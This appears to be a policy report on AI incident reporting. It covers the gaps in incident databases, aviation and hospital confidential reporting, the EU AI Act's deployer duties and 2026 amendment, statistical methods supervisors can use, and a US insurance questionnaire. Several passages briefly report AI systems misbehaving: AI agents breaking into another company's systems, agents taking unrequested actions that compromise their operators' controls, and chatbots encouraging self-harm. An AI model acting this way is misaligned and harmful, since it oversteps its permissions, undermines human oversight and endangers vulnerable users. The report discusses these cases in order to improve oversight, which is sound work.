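An editor first saves the source, such as the court document or a news article, as a report. The editor then creates the incident, dating it to the day of the filing even if the press noticed weeks later, and writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor lists the firm as the deployer and adds the general label "law firms" so that researchers can find similar cases. The court and the parties to the case can be listed as harmed. If the firm has not disclosed which tool it used, the editor must not guess the developer. Editors add later articles, apologies and penalties to the same entry.

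| Missing fact | What a public source may show | What the firm could add |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of use | One faulty filing | How many documents it drafted with AI that year |
| System version | A general type, such as a legal drafting tool | The product, version and settings |
| Human checks | That the errors reached the court | Who reviewed the draft, and how often reviewers catch such errors |
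| Correction | A replacement filing or a penalty | What it changed afterwards, and whether errors became rarer |

The AIID's own rules make the third gap unavoidable. If someone catches the errors in a private draft, the event does not normally count as an incident. If one of the system's built-in safeguards stops an event, it does not usually count as a near miss. These rules are reasonable for an archive of public sources, since an error caught inside an office rarely becomes public. But they mean the database contains the failures of human checking and almost none of the successes.

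Suppose a firm drafted 4,000 documents with AI in a year, and its reviewers caught errors in 117 of them but missed errors in three others. The AIID would have at most three entries about these documents. Nobody could tell from those entries that the reviewers had caught more than 97% of the faulty drafts.

The AI Incident Database records organisations' public responses to incidents. For example, it records that a social media company clearly explained how it removed a network of fake accounts, but not how it would prevent a recurrence. Many incidents prompt no response. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, and found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. The response depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how badly.

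### Which incidents reach a database

Before an incident appears in a database, someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and pass it to somebody who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If only half of the incidents that reached each of these six steps got past it, fewer than 2% of all incidents would appear in the database.

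Nobody knows what share of incidents reaches the databases, but it certainly differs between types of harm. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that produces a shocking reply for an American user, who posts it online. That incident is very likely to be recorded. If a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, the harm probably won't be recorded, because no single victim can see the pattern or afford to pursue it.

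*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of harm to children, shows the same bias. It drew 1,331 incidents from three databases that rely mainly on English-language sources. The study probably undercounts harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, because they rarely produce an event that anyone can report. Every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from a child.

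Decisions by employers and public bodies also make up a small part of the record. Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 entries that the AIID added from May to July 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup*. Scams and political manipulation accounted for 52, or 35%. Only eight concerned public bodies and automated decisions by institutions, and five concerned employment, pricing or profiling. Atherton warns against treating these counts as measures of how often each harm occurs. A fake video of a politician is public from the start, but job applicants seldom find out that software wrongly rejected them.

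### Duplicates and disagreements

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage, such as a report on a lawsuit, is likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

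A single entry can also cover many instances of harm. The same search of the AIID found 12 matches for 2025, which a language model estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six described individuals, but others described safety tests or whole groups of users, so a count of entries would give one about a single person the same weight as one about thousands.

Even people who read the same reports can disagree about how serious an incident was. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Incomplete incident reports were probably one reason they disagreed.

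Language models matched the reviewers' level of agreement on some questions, but four of the eight models did worse than chance on the risk categories of the EU AI Act. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the best model reached the human standard on all five sets of categories. They improved and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for others. A more accurate classifier would still lack the facts that the original reports left out.

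### Why the count rises

The AIID is growing faster. Atherton (2025) lists 101 new entry numbers for August to October 2025, and Atherton (2026) lists 108 for the next three months. The numbering implies another 109 from February to April 2026. The total for May to July was 148.

Part of that jump came from one editor's interest in Kosovo, a country with fewer than two million people that accounts for at least 15 of the 148 entries. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and worked backwards through the local press to find earlier cases. The entries record incidents that the international press had largely ignored, but they are not evidence that AI became more dangerous that summer.

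Press attention changes too. The OECD has observed that AI incidents seem to be getting more coverage while falling as a share of all AI news. But coverage may be a poor measure of danger. In aviation, news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as such accidents became rarer, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). With AI, individual failures may instead attract less attention as the technology becomes ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, raises this possibility and suggests that the growing underreporting probably outweighs the effect of public interest in AI.

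Greater use can raise the count of incidents even if a system is becoming safer. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a fall from 60% to about 33%. These estimates are rough because they apply one developer's figures to every chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen at only 59%. They were more confident about driverless cars, whose reported crashes nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025 while the estimated rate per mile fell by about 40%.

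Both calculations were possible because companies had published usage figures. No comparable figures exist for court filings drafted with AI or job applications ranked by it, so a rise in incidents involving either is much harder to interpret.

### Proposals for fuller reports

The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 so that countries could collect comparable information. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and the task. The OECD already uses some of them to organise its monitor, where a language model fills in the country, industry and severity from news articles. It is also developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources should help, because journalists can usually name the country and industry but seldom know which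 data or model version the organisation used.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed that mandatory incident reports include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET favours a system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

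Each channel makes up for a weakness in the others. Mandatory reporting is harder for organisations to ignore than an invitation to report, but the law has to define in advance what they must report. Voluntary reports can include near misses and unexpected problems, though Stein and colleagues caution that participation depends on companies' goodwill. Citizens can report harm that an organisation has missed or would rather not mention, and Stein and colleagues suggest an ombudsman to receive these reports. They also suggest that governments start with inexpensive monitoring of public sources and add reporting duties as they discover what is missing.

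A hybrid system could also show how much each channel misses. Suppose deployers report 100 incidents under a legal duty, citizens report 40, and ten incidents appear on both lists. Deployers reported a quarter of the incidents that citizens reported, so they may have left out about three-quarters of all incidents. The true share could be higher, because a serious incident is more likely than a minor one to appear on both lists.

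### Confidential reporting in aviation and hospitals

People are more willing to report mistakes if it is safe to do so. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report errors and close calls to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports, and publishes lessons from them in a newsletter. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

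Immunity removes a penalty, while anonymity also protects a person's reputation. Pilots in Greece told researchers that blame, stigma and worries about their careers discouraged them from reporting incidents, according to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*. A waiver of fines would do little about stigma. Feedback gives people a reason to report again by showing them that somebody used the information.

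Deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, which attributes this partly to the industry's continual examination of its own failures. Confidential reporting cannot explain the whole decline, since aircraft, training and accident investigations also improved. The investigations are also less complete than aviation's reputation suggests. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report.

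The record in hospitals is weaker. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' internal reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Staff often did not think of the events as reportable. Training and clear examples might fix that, but legal protection cannot. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions, which suggests that hospitals need to act on reports as well as collect them.

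The main objection to these protections is that they may shield wrongdoers. A company could report a dangerous product, receive immunity and keep selling it, while the people it had harmed lost their chance of compensation. But without any protection, Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a company's lawyers will make sure that its report contains as little as possible, because a candid account of what failed and when the company knew would help someone suing it.

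Aviation's limits are a sensible starting point. A recruiter or nurse who promptly reports an honest mistake should not be punished for it, but the employer should remain liable for the harm, and nobody should get immunity for deliberate misconduct. As with US hospitals' device reports, the courts could keep the report out of a lawsuit but let the victim use other records. Anonymity should also be limited. The body that receives the reports should keep the organisation's identity on file, because otherwise investigators cannot tell whether ten reports describe ten hospitals or one. It should also publish the product and version.

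### The 2026 rules for AI developers

American rules and proposals on AI incidents focus on the companies that build the most advanced models. Federal law contains no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Other laws cover some consequences of such behaviour. For example, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

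California's law and, from 2027, New York's require a small number of large developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires the reports to be public, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The thresholds for reporting are high. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, recounts that a developer's AI agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, and California officials said the event did not have to be reported. GovAI recommends that developers also report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

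In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises its operator's controls. It also covers near misses, and the agencies ask developers to keep secure logs and look for the root cause.

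These measures could reveal a lot about how models behave, but much less about ordinary harm at a bank, school or hospital. An overworked employee may accept a model's advice too readily, for example, but the developer might have nothing to report if the model never escaped anyone's control.

For a legal drafting tool, the developer could report that a certain version invents court cases, how often it does so in tests, and when a corrected version became available. Law firms could add how many documents they had drafted with that version, how many of the errors their reviewers caught, and whether errors became rarer after the update. If most firms using the same version had similar problems, the tool would probably be at fault. If one firm filed far more faulty documents than the others, a regulator would have good reason to examine how that firm checks its work. (The EU AI Act does place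 a reporting duty on deployers as well as developers, but only for serious incidents involving high-risk systems.)

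## What the EU AI Act requires deployers to report

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, the companies that market AI systems or put them into service under their own name. But deployers of high-risk systems must keep records, inform the people affected and report serious incidents. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone most of these deployer duties until December 2027 or later.

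The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems with a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, assessing borrowers, deciding who can receive public benefits and identifying people by their faces. The second is AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. If a provider concludes that a system with an Annex III use poses no significant risk, its deployers have none of the high-risk duties.

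### The duties and who receives the information

The table covers the duties that produce information about a system in use. The market surveillance authority is the national regulator that enforces the Act.

| Duty | Who has it | Who receives the information | Public by law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Every deployer | The provider; also the authority if there is a risk | No |
| Keep logs | Deployers that control them | Authorities that ask | No |
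| Tell workers | Employers | Affected workers and their representatives | No |
| Tell people affected | Deployers using Annex III systems in decisions about people | Those people | No |
| Register the use | Public bodies | The EU database | Yes, with exceptions such as policing |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | The authority | A summary, from public bodies only |
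| Report yearly on after-the-event biometric identification | Organisations that use it | The authority and the data protection regulator | No |
| Report serious incidents | Every deployer | The provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority | No |

*Article 26* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight and monitor how the system works. If a deployer suspects that the system is a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell both the provider or distributor and the authority. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring reports of near misses, because the duty applies even if no harm has occurred. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the financial rules on internal governance.

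Deployers have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. The duty covers only logs under their control, so it may not apply to records that a vendor holds. Nobody outside the organisation routinely sees the logs. If an applicant suspects discrimination a year later, the logs may no longer exist.

Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people that an Annex III system is helping to make a decision about them. Job applicants in the EU will therefore know that software assessed them, which applicants to Workday's customers often could not tell. (Separate data protection rules govern what the police have to tell people.)

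### The EU database

Public bodies must register before they use an Annex III system, and may not use one that is missing from the database. Private deployers have no such duty, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms. If a retailer buys a hiring tool, the database will contain the provider's description of the tool but nothing about the retailer.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists five items for a public body's entry: its contact details, the name of the person submitting the entry, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of two impact assessments, one on fundamental rights and one on data protection. The form has no fields for the number of decisions, overrides, complaints or incidents. The American inventory also lacks these fields, although it contains many more questions.

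The European Commission's *Article 49* puts police, migration and border uses in a section of the register that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. These entries leave out both summaries. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the water or electricity supply, go into national registers instead. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the rest of the register to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable.

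In August 2026, the European Commission's online prototype, *Deployments*, listed 22 uses. These are evidently test data, since one shows a border agency with an agricultural monitor and another belongs to "Demo Deployer". The list gives each system's name, deployer, area of use, status and date. A reader of a real list like this could learn that a city used a benefits tool, but not whether the tool had handled 50 claims or 50,000.

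### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess how an Annex III system could affect people's rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment describes:

- how the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it intends to use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks to them
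- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints

The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples. The duty also applies to companies that use AI to assess borrowers or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses an AI hiring tool is exempt and does not have to produce an assessment or a database entry.

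The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the Commission's AI Office must write. The deployer must update the assessment if anything in it changes, but the article does not clearly require it to notify the authority again. The authority may therefore have only a forecast made before the system was first used, with no information about what happened afterwards.

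### Yearly reports on biometric searches

The Act's strictest reporting rules for deployers cover biometric identification carried out after the event, which includes retrospective face searches. London's police publish no regular figures on their searches of this kind.

In the EU, police will need authorisation to use AI to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They will need it within 48 hours at the latest, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They will not need it for the first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data connected with it. They must document each use in the police file and show the record to regulators on request.

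Deployers must also send a yearly report on their use of these systems to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. They can leave out sensitive operational details and combine several deployments in one report. The Act does not list what the report must contain, so a police force could give the number of searches, possible matches, rejected matches and refused authorisations, or describe its use in general terms. There is no duty to publish the report.

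### A serious incident, step by step

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Suppose a retail chain compares selection rates and discovers that its hiring tool has been rejecting almost every woman who applied for warehouse work. The harm is discrimination, so the third result is the relevant one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets this result as covering only breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender and a credit system that excludes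 people from certain neighbourhoods.

The retailer has to inform the provider immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. In its draft, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

The provider must then report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, immediately and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement, which can mean the same unlawful practice harming people in at least three EU countries at once. If the tool is rejecting women at employers in France, Spain and Poland, the two-day limit could apply. The retailer is unlikely to know about the other employers, but the provider could check. If the provider needs more time, it may submit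 an incomplete report first.

The provider has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could make the cause harder to establish. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. Those seven days appear to run from the provider's report, even though the authority would already have heard from the retailer. If the provider learned of the problem on day 1 and used all 15 days, its report would arrive on day 16 and the authority would have until day 23. The authority also has to inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights and notify the Commission.

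Under the 2026 amendment, the provider will usually report to the AI Office instead of the national authority if the same company or group built both the tool and the general-purpose model behind it. The retailer would still deal with its national authority, so the two regulators would have to combine the provider's and the retailer's accounts.

### When the deployer has to report in the provider's place

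If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting rules apply to the deployer, with any necessary adjustments. The Commission's draft would treat a provider as unreachable if it did not answer within 24 hours, and leaves space for further examples.

The retailer would then have to meet the provider's deadlines and perhaps take on the provider's duty to investigate. It could supply the applications, rankings and hiring decisions, but it probably could not explain why the model had marked women down. The rule is still useful when a vendor has gone out of business, since otherwise nobody would have to make the full report. An organisation that builds a high-risk system for its own use doesn't need this rule, because it is both the provider and the deployer.

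The duty begins only when the deployer has identified a serious incident, so a retailer that does not look for discrimination may have nothing to report. Colorado's abandoned law had the same weakness. The draft also excludes incidents caused by unexpected misuse or errors by the system's users. That is sensible for a reporting system designed to find faulty products, but it leaves out mistakes that only a deployer is likely to know about.

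The draft is not entirely clear about small-scale harm. It gives one person's wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm, but it also requires large-scale interference, which seems to exclude that case. DLA Piper (2025) noted that industry had widely criticised the vague terms in the Act's definition.

The Commission published the draft and a reporting template in September 2025 and asked for comments by 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so the 24-hour limit remains a proposal.

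### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules had been due to apply six days later. The deployer's duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

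The new dates cover the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets out the deployer's main duties. The rules on registration and on providers' incident reports are in other parts and keep their original date of 2 August 2026. But these rules depend on a system being high-risk, and the test for that does not apply yet, so they probably have little practical effect before December 2027, although this is not explicit in the amendment.

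The high-risk rules will not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so an employer could start using an unchanged hiring tool from 2027 in 2029 without taking on the deployer's duties. The postponement gives providers 16 more months to put Annex III systems on the market under the old rules, which enlarges the exemption. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

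The amendment did not change the registration form for public bodies, but it shortened the form for providers that consider their Annex III system not high-risk. These providers must still register and name the exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons in the database. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but the public cannot see why a provider thinks a hiring tool poses little risk.

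The amendment also lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, in a fundamental rights assessment instead of repeating the analysis. They can now process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough and they follow strict safeguards. This removes an obstacle to discovering discrimination, but the amendment does not require anyone to look for it.

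Some duties already apply. Since February 2025, deployers have had to avoid prohibited practices and help their staff understand the AI they use, though the amendment softened the second duty. The Act's separate transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that these rules require banks to tell customers when they are using a chatbot. None of these duties produces figures on how a system performs.

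### Volumes and overrides in the legal text

The Act does not explicitly require deployers to report how many times they used a system, even for biometric identification. The yearly biometric report has to cover "use", which suggests numbers, but the Act does not specify which ones. The impact assessment must state how often the deployer intends to use a system, but a bank could probably answer "daily" without estimating how many loan applications it would assess.

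The Act does not require deployers to report how often the people overseeing a system override it. Deployers must appoint those people, and the impact assessment must describe the oversight arrangements. The logs might help an investigator work out the override rate, but they contain only what the system records automatically, and a recruiter's final decision may be in a different program.

The Act requires a report of each serious incident, but these reports do not have to include how many times the system was used. An authority would have to ask for those totals before it could compare the incident rates of two credit systems.

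### Should deployers have to report less or more?

The strongest reason for lighter duties is that organisations often have to report the same event more than once. A bank may already have to report a major computer failure under the EU's financial resilience rules and a leak of personal data under data protection law. Under cybersecurity rules, operators of essential services may have to send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

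The Act already removes some of this overlap. If an Annex III system is already subject to equivalent reporting rules, only breaches of fundamental rights have to be reported under the AI Act. The same limit applies to medical devices, so a tumour missed by an AI scanner would normally be reported under the medical device rules. The Act's incident reporting rules don't apply to cars or aircraft. The amendment treats machinery similarly, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

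Cost is another reason, particularly for small organisations. The European Parliament and Council found that compliance had been more burdensome than expected. The delay also made practical sense, because deployers have to monitor systems according to the provider's instructions, and many providers were still waiting for the standards that would help them comply.

These arguments are weaker against reporting volumes and overrides. The overlapping rules mostly concern outages, security breaches and injuries, so a bank that reported how often its loan officers overruled a credit model would not be duplicating another report. Vendors could build the count into their software to limit the cost for small deployers. Calls to weaken the Act further also face opposition. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back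 full enforcement.

The Commission could improve the figures without another change in the law. The AI Office could include a field for the expected number of decisions per month in the impact assessment template. The amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the deployer's duties and to publish guidance, with a template, by September 2027 on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. The Commission could recommend counting uses and overrides in both documents. But guidance can explain a legal duty more easily than it can create one, so deployers might be free to ignore the recommendation.

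National governments have more room to act in two areas. They can adopt stricter laws on after-the-event biometric identification. They can also give workers stronger protection when employers use AI, according to the Act's text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A government could therefore require its police to publish the number of searches, rejected matches and refused authorisations. It could also require employers to tell staff representatives how often managers overrule a system that evaluates workers.

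## How supervisors turn deployers' reports into risk monitoring

A supervisor, meaning a regulator that oversees a group of organisations such as a country's insurers, needs usage figures as well as the incident reports that the EU AI Act will produce, so that it can work out the risk in each decision. Five incidents in 10,000 decisions means a risk 100 times higher than five incidents in a million.

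The count still matters because it shows the total harm. An insurer that wrongs one customer in 200,000 but decides 100 million claims wrongs 500 people. An insurer with a much worse rate, one in 2,000, but only 10,000 claims wrongs five. A supervisor looking for a faulty product would start with the second insurer, but one trying to help the most people might start with the first. The denominator also has to suit the question, as the two false-alert rates for London's facial recognition cameras show.

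### What a clean record proves

Many deployers will report no incidents, and a supervisor has to decide how much weight to give these reports. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, a system with no incidents in n uses could still have a true incident rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

The rule follows from simple probability. If each use has a chance p of causing an incident, the chance of no incidents in n uses is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A rate higher than 3/n would therefore have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time.

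A council that has put 3,000 benefit claims through a system without an incident cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, because a system with that rate would still have a clean record about 5% of the time. To show that the rate was below one in 100,000, the council would need 300,000 claims without an incident, and it might never process that many.

The rule assumes that staff notice and report every incident. If they report only a share d, the limit rises to 3/(dn). At 14%, the estimated share of harmful events that staff report in US hospitals, 3,000 uses without a report would be compatible with one incident in every 140 uses. The rule also assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, so a clean record with adult patients is weak evidence that the tool will be safe for children.

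### Pooling reports

Suppose 50 hospitals use the same tool 4,000 times a year each, and it fails once in 20,000 uses. Each hospital would have an 18% chance of seeing a failure in a given year and would wait five years on average for its first. In a typical year, about 41 hospitals would see no failures, eight would see one and perhaps one would see two. Each of the eight could reasonably attribute the tool's failure to bad luck.

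Together, the hospitals use the tool 200,000 times and can expect ten failures. That is enough to look for a common cause, to estimate the failure rate roughly (between one in 11,000 and one in 42,000), and to notice if the tool gets worse. If an update made the tool fail four times as often, a single hospital would still have a 45% chance of a year without a failure, but the combined total would rise from about ten to about 40.

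Pooling reports works only if the hospitals use the same identifier for the system. If one hospital lists a tool under the vendor's name and another lists it under a local project name, a supervisor may not realise that both are reporting on the same product.

They also need to record the version. If half of the hospitals had installed the faulty update, the pool would contain about 25 failures, or one in 8,000 uses. That rate would be wrong for both versions, since the old one fails once in 20,000 uses and the new one once in 5,000.

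Supervisors may need to know more than which version of a model a deployer uses. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, gave American insurance regulators an example in August 2026, according to minutes from their national association (NAIC, 2026). When the UK AI Security Institute let models process ten times as much text while attempting simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by 59% without retraining. Two deployers with the same model could therefore have quite different systems if one gives it more time, better tools or wider permissions. Deployers should report major settings like these along with the version.

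Finally, the hospitals have to agree on what counts as a failure. If 25 of them report only errors that harmed a patient and the rest also report errors that a nurse caught, the total will depend mostly on how many hospitals of each kind are in the pool. Hospitals can report both kinds of error if they count them separately.

### Under-reporting

A deployer that looks hard for incidents will find more of them, so the most careful organisation can appear the most dangerous. The table shows two invented hospitals and what an auditor might find by checking a random sample of 2,000 uses at each.

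| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in the year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual incidents | 50 | 100 |
| Incidents in the hospital's report | 40 | 20 |
| Incidents in the auditor's sample | 10 | 20 |
| Of those, incidents the hospital had reported | 8 | 4 |

Hospital A reports twice as many incidents as Hospital B but actually has half as many. The auditor can correct this by multiplying the incidents in each sample by five, which gives 50 for Hospital A and 100 for Hospital B.

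Even so, an audit of this size would be better at detecting poor reporting than at ranking the hospitals by safety. The gap between reporting eight out of ten incidents and reporting four out of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance. But ten incidents in a sample are compatible with a true total of about 25 to 90, and 20 incidents with a total of about 60 to 155. Those ranges overlap, so a supervisor could tell Hospital B to improve its reporting but would need a larger sample before calling it more dangerous.

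A second source of data can be cheaper than an audit, because a supervisor can look for overlap between the lists, as with reports from deployers and citizens. Suppose an insurer reports 60 claims that its software wrongly rejected, customers bring 50 such cases to the regulator, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The insurer has reported 40% of the regulator's cases, which suggests that there were probably at least 150 wrong rejections in total, including 60 on neither list. (Insurance claims served as a similar outside check on Waymo's crash rates.)

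A supervisor can also calculate which deployers report suspiciously few failures. Suppose a tool fails once in 20,000 uses across all reporting deployers. At that rate, a hospital group that used it 200,000 times should have had about ten failures, and the chance of having none is less than one in 20,000. The group may have found a better way to use the tool, which others could learn from, but more likely nobody is recording the failures. It would not be suspicious for a small clinic to report no failures after 2,000 uses.

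Incident databases do not allow this kind of check, because they lack usage figures.

### When to raise an alarm

Failure counts vary by chance from year to year, so a supervisor needs to decide in advance how many failures should trigger an investigation. For the 50 hospitals, which expect ten failures a year, the table shows how often each threshold would raise a false alarm in a normal year and how often it would miss a doubling of the failure rate.

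| Failures needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a normal year | Chance of missing a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 4% |
| 16 | 5% | 16% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 47% |

No threshold is good at both catching failures and avoiding false alarms. The right choice depends on how bad a failure is and how much an investigation costs. If a failure can kill a patient and an investigation takes a few phone calls, the supervisor should set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. A higher threshold makes sense before it orders hospitals to stop using a tool that helps most of their patients.

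False alarms also add up across products. A supervisor that checked 200 tools once a year, with a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, would investigate about ten tools a year that were working properly. Monthly checks would catch a sudden change sooner, but each tool would then have 12 chances a year to trigger a false alarm instead of one.

More data eases the trade-off between false alarms and missed increases. With 200 hospitals instead of 50, supervisors would expect 40 failures in a normal year and 80 if the rate doubled. A threshold of 55 would raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time and miss a doubling less than 1% of the time.

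### The American insurance regulators' questionnaire

US states regulate insurance separately and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In March 2026, 12 states began to pilot the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a common set of questions about insurers' use of AI. The states are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The tool has since become the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). It adds to regulators' existing examinations, and states can change the questions or add their own.

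The table summarises the draft of August 2026, the fifth version.

| Part | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| Exhibit A | Number of AI systems in use and recently introduced, number of models that affect consumers or finances, and their purposes, for each of 13 areas such as underwriting, claims and fraud; a list of models |
| Exhibit B | How the insurer governs AI, including the board's role, testing, vendors and complaints |
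| Exhibit C | For high-risk models: name, version, purpose, vendor, start date, limitations, testing and any action by regulators |
| Exhibit D | Which of 25 types of data the models use, such as income, driving behaviour or medical records, and who supplies them |

Regulators can start with Exhibit A and ask for the rest only if the answers give them reason to. Exhibit C includes a useful question about whether a model makes decisions itself, suggests them to a person or only provides information. An insurer can answer this question more easily than a US federal agency can decide whether an output is "a principal basis" for a decision.

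However, the questionnaire counts systems and models rather than decisions. An insurer would report one claims model whether it handled 500 claims or five million. Exhibit B covers whether a system handles a high volume of transactions, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether a person is involved, but the insurer can answer in words rather than numbers. None of the four parts has a field for the number of decisions, overrides or incidents. States are free to add questions, so they could request these numbers, at least for the high-risk models in Exhibit C, for which the insurer already has to supply the version number.

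Regulators have so far learned more from the pilot about their questions than about the risks. In March, NAIC (2026) reported that most states had chosen between one and ten insurers and that two had chosen more than ten. Because regulators picked the companies, the insurers' answers could not show how common AI is in the industry, even if NAIC published them. By June, according to NAIC (2026), at least one state had reached Exhibit C, while others had not yet sent their first questions because they wanted to combine them with a scheduled examination. Regulators had found that AI use varied widely between companies and types of insurance, and that some of their own questions and definitions were unclear.

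One difficulty concerned generalised linear models, a standard statistical technique in insurance for estimating, for example, how a driver's age affects the chance of an accident. An insurer might have a great many of these and one new chatbot. Adding them together would hide the chatbot, rather as NASA's research projects swelled the American government's AI inventory. The August draft therefore counts generalised linear models, generative or agentic models and other models separately. (Agentic systems carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person's input at each one.)

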